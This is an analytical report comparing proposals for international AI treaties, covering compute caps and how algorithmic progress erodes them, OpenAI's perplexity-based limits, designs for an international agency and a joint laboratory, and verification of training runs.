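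The lower thresholds weaken too, but they start much further below the level considered dangerous. Miotti's Danger Threshold is a thousand times lower than his cap. At a threefold annual rate, it would take more than six years before a developer could build, without being regulated, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP in 2023. At a sixfold rate, it would take almost four. The MIRI draft sets its reporting threshold only a hundred times below its prohibition threshold, a gap that would close in about four years at the threefold rate and two and a half at the sixfold rate.

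The formula assumes that the cap itself leaves *a* unchanged, which may be wrong in either direction. Researchers test new methods on large training runs, so banning those runs could slow their work. But a company that can't use more compute has more reason to work on using it efficiently.

### How fast methods improve

Scher and colleagues use only one yearly rate, a factor of three, which they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues (a different Ho from the lead author of the 2023 paper on international institutions). Anson Ho's group collected more than 200 test results for language models built between 2012 and 2023 and worked out how the compute needed to reach the same score at predicting text changed over time. It halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year.

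The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is wide, running from 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. Over three years, the slow end turns a cap of 10^24 into an effective 6 × 10^24, and the fast end turns it into 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate that a 2023 cap has weakened by a factor of 27 is therefore in the middle of a range from 6 to about 150.

The estimate also covers only the first stage of training, so it misses gains from post-training, and its data end in 2023. MIRI has since published a higher estimate for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a model that someone else has already built. Followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. The catch-up rate may be more relevant to a cap adopted today, since developers working under it would be trying to reproduce abilities that larger models already have.

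Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, which would give the parties plenty of warning.

Some evidence suggests that the pace rose in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that OpenAI's models improved steeply that year at predicting text, which the company attributed mainly to long-term research and investment in compute and only partly to automation. Larger training runs also improve prediction, so the improvement does not give a value for *a*. However, AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models, and its chief scientist expected an "avalanche" of basic advances as soon as 2027.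 If he is right, any rate measured on data up to 2023 is too low.

### From a freeze to a rollback

Developers have also spent far more on training since 2023, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP is now too strict for some purposes and too lax for others. In 2023 it would have prohibited GPT-4 and a few other models. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had exceeded it in training.

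They plot well-known models of recent years against the thresholds of their draft, cautioning that companies publish little and only some of the estimates are reliable. The cap would outlaw several capable models that slightly exceed it, but would soon permit others just as good. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, about 5 × 10^24. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap one year after its release in December 2024. Matching gpt-oss-120B would take about a year and a half, until early 2027.

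Miotti's ban on possession and use would be hard to apply to them, because developers have published the weights of many such models (the numbers that make up a trained system) and people all over the world have copies. The MIRI draft would instead let people go on running existing models and prohibit only new training above the limits. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training and fall under the limit of 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody could use a large old model as the starting point for a much stronger new one.

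States have agreed to reductions before. The Washington treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Those governments owned the weapons they gave up, but most large AI models belong to private companies, which would lose the right to build successors to their main products.

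A government that wanted only to freeze AI at its present level would have to set the limit above GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at least twenty times the figure in the drafts. Better methods would weaken that limit as fast as a lower one, and it would allow more dangerous models from the start. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave a buffer against such improvements. If they want to keep AI below the level of models like DeepSeek-V3, the buffer lasts about a year at the rate of improvement they use.

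### What a training cap does not count

A limit on training does not cover the compute people use to run a finished model. This mattered little in 2023, when a chatbot answered almost at once. Since 2024, when OpenAI introduced its o-series, developers have sold models that work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and these models generally do better with more computing time. Scher and colleagues see this trend as an early sign that their approach may stop working. They write that if someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe when run on enough chips, governments will also have to control its use, with more intrusive measures than those in the draft.

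The draft also permits improvements that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better instructions or software that lets the model use other programs, and explicitly excludes them from its list of restricted methods. It limits post-training, which changes the weights, but neither its definitions nor its article on training contains a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could argue that ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each are all legal. Inspectors would know about these runs because each exceeds the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP, but runs just under that level would need no report.

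The MIRI draft is more careful about how to count a single run. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and an operation on 8-bit numbers does less work than one on 16-bit numbers. The draft counts a run as either its total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 1.2 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers therefore exceeds the cap, although it is equivalent to only 6 × 10^23 operations at 16 bits. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers also exceeds it, because it is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^24 at 16 bits. Miotti's text applies its threshold to AI systems, whereas the MIRI draft applies its threshold to training runs, which are easier for an inspector to define but also easier for a developer to split.

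### Changing the number

With the yearly conferences that Miotti proposed, threefold annual progress in algorithms would triple the effective cap between meetings, even if each meeting fully restored it. If a new method as powerful as the transformer appeared the week after a meeting, the cap could go unadjusted for almost a year.

The MIRI draft would allow much faster changes. The Director-General, who heads the agency that runs the agreement, could change a FLOP threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's governing council approved it. This power would mainly be useful against sudden jumps, because steady progress weakens a cap by only about 10 per cent a month at a threefold rate a year and 16 per cent at a sixfold rate.

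MIRI's researchers have published two versions of the draft, which differ on who decides after the thirty days. In the web version, from If Anyone Builds It, a council of fifteen states decides. If the states cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting is enough. The quorum is ten, so six votes could keep a lower cap in place. In the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either could end the change by refusing to approve it.

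The two versions have the same FLOP figures, but the paper has much stricter rules for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In the web version, a developer's government reports the planned run and may treat it as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, a period the agency can extend. In the paper, training cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. The developer may also use only techniques on an approved list, which limits the gains from better methods within the cap. The paper also adds a memory threshold to the definition of a large group of chips, so that a developer cannot avoid registration by using slow chips with large memory.

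Under both versions, the cap reverts to the old number if the council cannot agree, and that number becomes a weaker limit every month. A clause that lowered the cap automatically each year, unless members voted to keep it, would put the burden of winning a vote on those who wanted a looser limit. The rate of reduction would be hard to choose. With a threefold yearly reduction, the cap would be eight times too loose after three years if methods improved sixfold a year, and almost five times too strict if they improved only 1.8-fold a year.

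The reductions cannot continue forever, because the cap eventually falls to a level that ordinary equipment can reach. After six years of threefold reductions, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would stand at about 1.4 × 10^21, which a single H100 at half speed could perform in sixteen days. The limit on unregistered chips has the same problem. To give the same protection after three years, it would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, less than one chip. Scher and colleagues conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and that there would be no acceptable way to monitor them all. This is their main reason for wanting to ban research into better training methods. Without such a ban, a compute cap would work for only a limited number of years.

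### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, a long-established measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a test text the model did not see in training, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Lower scores are better. Assuming OpenAI uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means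 about 47 per cent.

According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's scores were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The company saw new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appear below 0.8. Its models began to solve open problems in mathematics after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning steps a model writes out. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki gave neither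 a first limit nor a date.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, took the proposal further. Altman and Greg Brockman, who in 2023 had argued against trying to stop superintelligence, now wanted limits on how far it could surpass people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits would be based on perplexity and other tests, and would move as safety techniques improved. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing a limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The post did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play.

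A treaty that limited perplexity instead of compute would avoid much of the ageing problem. If a new method lets a developer reach a score of 0.76 with a third of the compute, a limit at 0.76 still applies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, who made this point in a personal capacity. The employee thought perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because gains in efficiency appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

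A perplexity limit would instead age because the score describes a model after its first stage of training and leaves out what developers add later. The AI newsletter writer thezvi observed that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have done little to hold back the models of 2025. Pachocki acknowledges, in a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

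Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explained that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. The effect could be large. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the second will score 0.76 when the first scores 0.91. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-4 and a model that solves open mathematical problems, and it comes entirely from how the two models split words.

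Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested a fairly simple solution, which is to divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, since that number is the same for every model. Microsoft also showed that companies can compare models directly when they cooperate. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text, splitting words the same way, and reported 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

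Companies now benefit from good scores, but under a limit, a company close to the threshold would benefit from a bad one, which it could get by excluding the kind of text used in the test from its training data. There may also be few suitable limits. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that near that score, small improvements will correspond to large gains in ability, so successive limits would have to be closer together.

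Perplexity also doesn't settle which number is dangerous. OpenAI can match past scores with the abilities that appeared at them, but thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted those matches in advance. FLOP thresholds have the same defect, but a developer knows roughly how many FLOP a run will use before starting it. A developer can also forecast perplexity, with more effort. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described predicting the model's final score from training runs that used a thousandth of the compute or less.

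A perplexity limit would be harder for outsiders to check than a compute cap. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing the model, but to check a perplexity score they would need to run the test themselves, on a model that its owner may regard as a trade secret or a state secret. InfoCom reported that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

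## The international agency and the joint laboratory

Someone has to adjust a limit on AI training, whether it is set in FLOP or in perplexity, approve the work it still allows, and decide when to lift it. Several of the 2023 proposals gave some of these jobs to a new international agency. The strictest also provided for a joint laboratory, run by many governments, which could keep building powerful AI after everyone else had to stop. A government founding either body after a crisis would have to settle who votes, who pays and who can be outvoted, and the 2023 proposals contain very little about this.

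### What the 2023 agencies would have done

The inspectorate OpenAI proposed would have supervised projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies, class it among those that would enforce rules. OpenAI's founders wanted it to concentrate on threats to human survival and let individual countries decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. An agency that waited for capability tests would arrive after the developer had built the model, so in practice it would have had to choose which projects to inspect by their computing power.

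Of the four bodies that Ho and colleagues described, only the standards organisation could help stop a developer from repeating a disaster. The scientific commission could explain what had happened, another body would spread access to AI, and the fourth would research AI safety. The standards organisation might check compliance by relying on developers' own reports or by finding and inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues doubted that the organisation could persuade enough states to join.

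Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify states and leave each state to regulate its own developers, which would mostly keep international inspectors out of companies. According to Maas and Villalobos, Trager's group thought this would protect trade secrets better than international inspection, because a company would normally deal only with its own regulator. The organisation could provide monitors to governments that had none. Certified states could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified states and stop selling those states specialised hardware.

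Certification would suit a crisis that began with lax national oversight, because it puts pressure on the government responsible. But it would work slowly, through trade, and would not give anyone the power to stop a particular training run within a week.

Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions by 2023. They also listed basic design questions that remained open, including whether members should decide by consensus or majority, and how an agency should change its mandate as the technology changes. They warned that people who model plans on bodies founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since. Governments now extend existing rules or give existing organisations extra work more often than they found new organisations.

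### Miotti's promise to negotiate

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) includes an agency in its treaty, but only as a subject for later talks under Article VI. If those talks succeeded, the agency would verify compliance, study very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, and adjust the compute thresholds. There are no rules on its membership, voting, funding or staff.

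Other articles depend on this missing agency. States would have to report large concentrations of advanced hardware to "relevant international authorities", which Miotti does not name. The only existing body with a role is the UN Security Council, to which states would report anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous AI. Any of its five permanent members could veto a response. The treaty also has no rule for how its yearly conference on the thresholds would reach a decision.

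Promises to negotiate have a mixed record at best. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons. The treaty's inspections worked better because the IAEA had existed since 1957 and could carry them out. If Anyone Builds It points out that AI has no such body, so an AI treaty has to create one.

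### The agency in the MIRI draft

Article III of the MIRI draft, in the web version from If Anyone Builds It, creates the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) outright. The agency has three organs, with almost the same names as those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons:

- The Conference of the Parties consists of all member states, with one vote each, and meets at least once a year. It decides overall policy, adopts the budget and elects members of the council.
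- The Executive Council has 15 members. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom). The other ten go to elected states from different regions, which serve for two years. The council appoints the agency's head, supervises its staff and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.
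- The Technical Secretariat does the daily work under a Director-General, who serves four years and may serve a second term. It starts with seven divisions, including two that deal with chips and one that decides which AI research to ban.

Like the UN Security Council, the council has five permanent and ten elected members, but none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, so eight members could order a challenge inspection in the United States or China against the votes of both. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if every member takes part, so the ten elected members could do it even if all five permanent members voted against them.

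Baruch also tried to remove the veto in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent, since the United States, Russia and China have all joined it although its executive council has no vetoes. But these governments valued chemical weapons less than the United States and China now value AI, and American and Chinese negotiators would probably attack this part of the draft first.

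The permanent seats also have little to do with a country's role in the AI industry. Russia would have one, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip industry, would have to win elections. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the states most advanced in atomic technology. A similar rule for AI would give seats to the countries whose cooperation the agency would most need.

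All member states would pay for the ISIA, on a scale derived from the UN's and within a minimum and maximum that the council sets. On the UN's present scale, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. The two could therefore provide around two-fifths of the money while holding two of the 15 council votes. States could also contribute voluntarily, for example to fund safety research or help other members use AI. The draft contains no estimate of the budget and no penalty for failing to pay.

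This version therefore settles most of what Article VI of Miotti's treaty left to later talks, including membership, voting, management and funding. MIRI's researchers leave much of the rest to unfinished annexes, which would define an AI chip, list chipmaking equipment, and describe how the agency monitors factories and training runs. They defend this by pointing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left inspection details to agreements between each state and the IAEA. Leaving details for later is reasonable for technical methods, which will change anyway, but less so for Annex A, which would distribute the ten elected seats among the world's regions, because delegations would fight over those seats from the first day.

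Some of the drafting also needs correcting. No article specifies what majority the conference needs. Article III requires only a simple majority for most council decisions, but Article IV requires two-thirds for exemptions from the training cap. The Director-General may abolish any division, including the one that Article VIII empowers to ban research. Article XII calls the agency "AIAI". Government lawyers could fix all this quickly.

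A more serious problem is that the agency would have little time to recruit staff. States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to move their large groups of AI chips into declared facilities, and the agency would have to monitor the move. But it could not hire anyone until the conference had elected a council and the council had appointed a Director-General. The states that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 set up a preparatory commission, which had four years to train inspectors before the convention took effect. The MIRI draft has nothing similar. Recruiting would be hard in any case, because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and the agency would need some of them to recognise such research.

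### A council of two

In the paper version of the draft, Scher and colleagues replace the ISIA with a coalition of member states under a council of the United States and China. The two versions share many articles but distribute power very differently.

| | Web version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISIA | Coalition with a technical body |
| Council | 15 states | United States and China, which may admit others |
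| Ordinary decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Veto | None | Every council member |
| States outside the council | One vote each in the yearly conference | No vote, but the council may invite them to its discussions |
| Who pays | All member states | Council members |

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond faster if few governments have to approve a change, and that no agreement would work without the United States and China. Their precedents are the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side checked the other without an agency in between. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign beside China, so they propose that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

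Other countries would get a poor bargain, giving up large training runs and opening their data centres to inspectors without having a vote. The technical body would also pass information about declared training runs to Washington and Beijing, so a French company's plans would reach the governments of its main competitors. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway because of American and Chinese influence, the offer of security and access to AI, and sanctions if necessary. This version would be quicker to agree after a crisis because only two governments need to be satisfied at first, but harder to present as an international body.

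### A laboratory with a monopoly

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC, a laboratory in which governments would take over the dangerous work instead of only inspecting it. They reasoned that checking finished models is too late because a model may develop harmful abilities during training. Somebody therefore has to supervise training constantly and be able to stop it, which they thought possible only if all of it happens in one place. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 reflected a similar distrust of inspection.

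Member states would first order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above the cap. These companies already record the size of their customers' jobs, so this step would require little new monitoring. Later, member states would track AI chips and refuse to export them to states that had not joined. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train above the cap.

The laboratory would start with models about as capable as the largest existing ones (GPT-4 at the time) and try to redesign them so that people could understand them and prove limits on their behaviour. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable models; otherwise it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its first products would be specialised scientific tools, perhaps for medicine, and all member states would share the results. General-purpose systems would follow once the laboratory had judged them safe enough.

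Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate groups and accept monitoring of their private lives, and anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. They suggested a neutral location such as Singapore. As evidence that large projects can keep secrets, they cited the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 workers. The example partly counts against them, because one of the project's physicists, Klaus Fuchs, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

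They also acknowledged that one laboratory would probably make slower progress than many competing groups, and that there was little evidence that safer designs would work. Including scientists from every member state would make leaks more likely, so they suggested letting all states join the moratorium while only a selected group did the most advanced research. The paper has no rules on who appoints the director or who decides that a system is safe. A body with a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology would need such rules more than an inspectorate does.

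According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's blueprint would bar even its joint laboratory from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used. The laboratory would also research ways of making AI do what people intend. A separate International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would run the treaty. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a third version in 2024. Under their proposal, a joint laboratory would take over above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could proceed above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

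In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted in July 2025), Belfield proposed a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies. He expected the cost of the largest training runs to rise to tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase their investment if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining large projects, and make agreements with adversaries only at the end.

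Belfield's partnership would be easier to start than MAGIC. It does not need a worldwide ban first, because it would gain its dominant position by absorbing other projects. Belfield thought it could be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one state or by technology companies. But a rival group of countries would run the laboratory for years before anyone offered China an agreement, and China might well respond by building its own.

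### Whether to exempt the laboratory from the cap

Critics of an exempt laboratory argue that it defeats the purpose of the cap. The cap makes sense if nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and in that case a system that escaped human control would be as harmful coming from an international laboratory as from a company. If the cap is high enough to mark a real danger, the laboratory should not pass it either, and if it is low enough that passing it is harmless, governments will want to pass it for their own projects. Critics also argue that a rule without exceptions is easier to defend in public.

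MAGIC's supporters partly answer this by saying the laboratory would work on different designs rather than simply build larger versions of current models, and would expand only after proving those designs safe. This answer depends on whether such designs exist and whether the people in charge would wait.

The stronger reply is that a cap could not be lifted without a laboratory. Under Article VI of Miotti's treaty, the agency may lift the Moratorium Threshold if it obtains compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. It is hard to see how it could obtain this evidence without building a system above the threshold. Article II requires every state to prohibit such systems and makes no exception for the agency, so the country hosting the agency's researchers would seem obliged to stop them.

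Scher and colleagues put the laboratory at the end of the process. They suggest lifting the restrictions only when researchers have a years-long record of solving AI control problems and experts agree that the methods would work for superintelligence. Their other suggested conditions are strong protection against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Until then, researchers could study existing models and train new ones below the cap.

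This disagreement depends on how much scientists can learn from weaker models. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. If they are right, research below the cap will never fully settle the question, and somebody will eventually have to take a risk in a laboratory. That is a good reason to delay the laboratory, but it does not show that the world can do without one. Bilge's upper limit is a reasonable compromise because it allows research beyond what companies may do but does not let the laboratory continue indefinitely.

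The MIRI draft has no joint laboratory. In the web version, the council may, by a two-thirds vote, exempt activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology if the Director-General considers them safe. An exempt project may train above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's supervision. The clause also covers "other activities" beyond those listed, and it sets no upper limit on an exempt project. Ten votes could therefore approve something close to a joint laboratory for one purpose at a time. A limit like Bilge's would prevent exemptions from gradually replacing the rule.

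Leaving out the laboratory also removes a possible incentive for states to accept a cap. Hausenloy and colleagues expected poorer countries to join MAGIC because they would get a share of its discoveries and some influence over a technology they could not afford to develop. Members of the MIRI agreement would keep the use of existing AI models and the right to buy chips, both of which they already have.

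### Belfield's staged route

Some researchers think that all these plans are unrealistic in the near future. Scholefield and colleagues cite critics who would rather strengthen existing bodies, because the great powers are rivals and treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. Belfield tried to avoid the problem by proposing to build an agency in small steps, beginning with what governments already do.

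His first institution is national regulation of the largest training runs. Companies would tell their governments about a planned run and assess its risks. They would protect their models from theft, report on the use of large data centres, and submit models to independent tests before release. Companies might eventually need a regulator's approval before each run.

The second is an International AI Agency that would make these national systems consistent. It would develop in five phases:

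1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share information and agree on common methods.
3. Governments use the AI summits to turn these methods into international standards.
4. The agency starts checking whether companies and states follow the standards, at first mainly by reading what they publish.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

Like the IAEA, the agency would work to spread the technology's benefits and make it safer. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the IAEA now has 178 member states.

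The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to meet the agency's standards. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met them, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to countries under IAEA safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. The agreement would need few founding members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps of chip production. The fourth institution is the US-led partnership.

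Governments have made little progress along this route. At Seoul in 2024 they promised to work on common thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France. That summit ended without agreed thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its declaration. The chip agreement would trade chips for compliance, which requires a government willing to withhold them. It was to grow out of American export controls, which Belfield expected to continue because both parties supported them. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a rule that would have limited chip sales country by country, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China.

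Belfield also thought the agency would probably start without China, because of American fears of espionage and Chinese anger over the export controls. China's absence might be acceptable for an agency that sets standards, but an agency enforcing a worldwide cap would fail without China, which already has companies close to the leading American ones.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have objected that inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, whereas AI is software that people can copy and send anywhere. Belfield accepts that this may be true of a finished model but argues that it is not true of training. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so he compares it to enriching uranium, which also needs large, conspicuous plants. He notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related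 goods under international export control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The comparison works for his own plan because the plan covers only training runs above about 10^26 FLOP and perhaps five to ten companies. It works less well for the MIRI draft, which requires reports on runs ten thousand times smaller and registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a rule that far more people could break.

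Belfield argues that a country cannot escape the agreement by stockpiling chips, because chips age and companies need a constant supply of new ones. This is true for a company trying to lead the industry, but a government that only wanted to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP could do so with a thousand older chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large data centres.

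Finished models remain the hardest part to control, because an agency cannot recover the copies once someone steals a model or a company publishes it. An AI inspectorate can therefore work only before and during training, whereas the IAEA can still look for uranium after it goes missing. If the next crisis comes from a model already in circulation, none of these agencies would have much to inspect.

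### Which clauses are ready

Governments could propose several parts of the ISIA article almost unchanged, including the conference with one vote for each state, the Director-General's appointment and term, and the funding scale. Most countries already accept similar arrangements in other organisations. A delegation would need only to add the majority required for conference decisions, which is missing, and a rule on unpaid contributions. The Director-General's power to change a threshold for thirty days is also ready to use, although states may want to limit how far a single change can go.

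Negotiators could use the 15-seat council as an opening offer. They would have to write Annex A and would probably change the permanent seats, and the United States and China would have to decide whether they could accept being outvoted. If they could not, the two-member council in the paper by Scher and colleagues is complete enough to be the basis of a bilateral agreement. Either text would need a clause creating a preparatory commission on the day of signature.

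Miotti's Article VI could be adopted as it stands, because it commits states only to talk. It would be most useful in the first weeks after a shock, if governments wanted to start a negotiation but could agree on nothing else. It should have a deadline, which Miotti did not include. The 1986 conventions took only four months, but the IAEA already had staff and guidelines.

No comparable text exists for MAGIC or for Belfield's partnership. Governments that wanted a joint laboratory would have to write rules from scratch on where it is located, who manages it and who owns its models, probably while also negotiating the cap that gives it a monopoly. Ho's four bodies and Trager's certification scheme have also been described but not drafted as clauses, though Trager's scheme could borrow from the audits that aviation authorities already use.

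The easiest part of Belfield's plan to adopt is a register of who owns each advanced AI chip, which does not need an international agency. He thinks it could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five of the six are American, so the United States could require most of the reports by domestic law, and an agency founded later could start from the resulting list of chips.

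## Verification: what the 2023 drafts left blank

A list of who owns AI chips does not show how the owners use them, so governments also need verification to enforce a cap on training. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, notes that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify compliance. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training larger models has little reason to stop training its own. The 2023 drafts offered less on verification than on almost any other subject.

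### Self-reporting in Miotti's treaty

Miotti's treaty covers verification in the four short paragraphs of Article V. Each state promises to build whatever infrastructure enforcement needs, and to report the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware". The states recognise that this reporting must allow full checks of declared facilities and the detection of secret ones. They also agree to negotiate in good faith on a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate within their borders.

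The third of these paragraphs requires something that self-reporting cannot deliver, because a state with a secret data centre will leave it out of its report. The article also has no figure for "large", no date for the first report and no rule on how often to update it. Article I defines advanced hardware as chips usable for building AI systems above the Danger Threshold, but it specifies no chip or speed. Without these details, even honest governments could submit lists that nobody could compare.

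Article IV is slightly more practical, though it relies on states to test themselves. Each would have to test regularly whether it could detect and halt a dangerous training run, or withdraw public access to a dangerous model.

The rules governments did adopt are not much stronger on verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute figures that companies report. President Biden's 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report large clusters, but only those above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

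### What researchers already knew in 2023

Miotti could have filled part of the gap from existing research. In March 2023, eight months before he published his treaty, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had described a complete system for checking large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) It has three parts:

1. Each AI chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
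2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how the weights in the snapshots came about. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of the training from these records and see whether the same weights come out.
3. Authorities monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked ones.

Shavit wanted the system to leave consumer devices alone and to keep models, training data and methods confidential.

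Snapshots are attractive because inspectors need to check only a few chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its owner has secretly used 1,000 of them for a prohibited run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of not being one of the 1,000, so the chance of missing the violation after *n* checks is 0.99^*n*, or about 5 per cent after 300 checks. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips used for the run and hardly at all on the size of the site.

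This works only if the firmware has saved accurate snapshots and all the site's chips are on the inspector's list. In 2023 nobody had built such a system, and checking a training run by repeating its steps was an open research problem. The same step gives slightly different numbers on different chips, so an inspector has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheat can try to hide within them. Miotti's preamble supports the search for "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance with hardware regulations", but his articles do not mention any.

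### Finding and registering the chips

The MIRI draft does contain a full system of checks, which begins with finding the chips. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, chips count together towards the limit of 16 Nvidia H100s if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second (faster than an ordinary internet connection) or work on the same job. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so a firm could keep two servers in its office but would have to declare a third.

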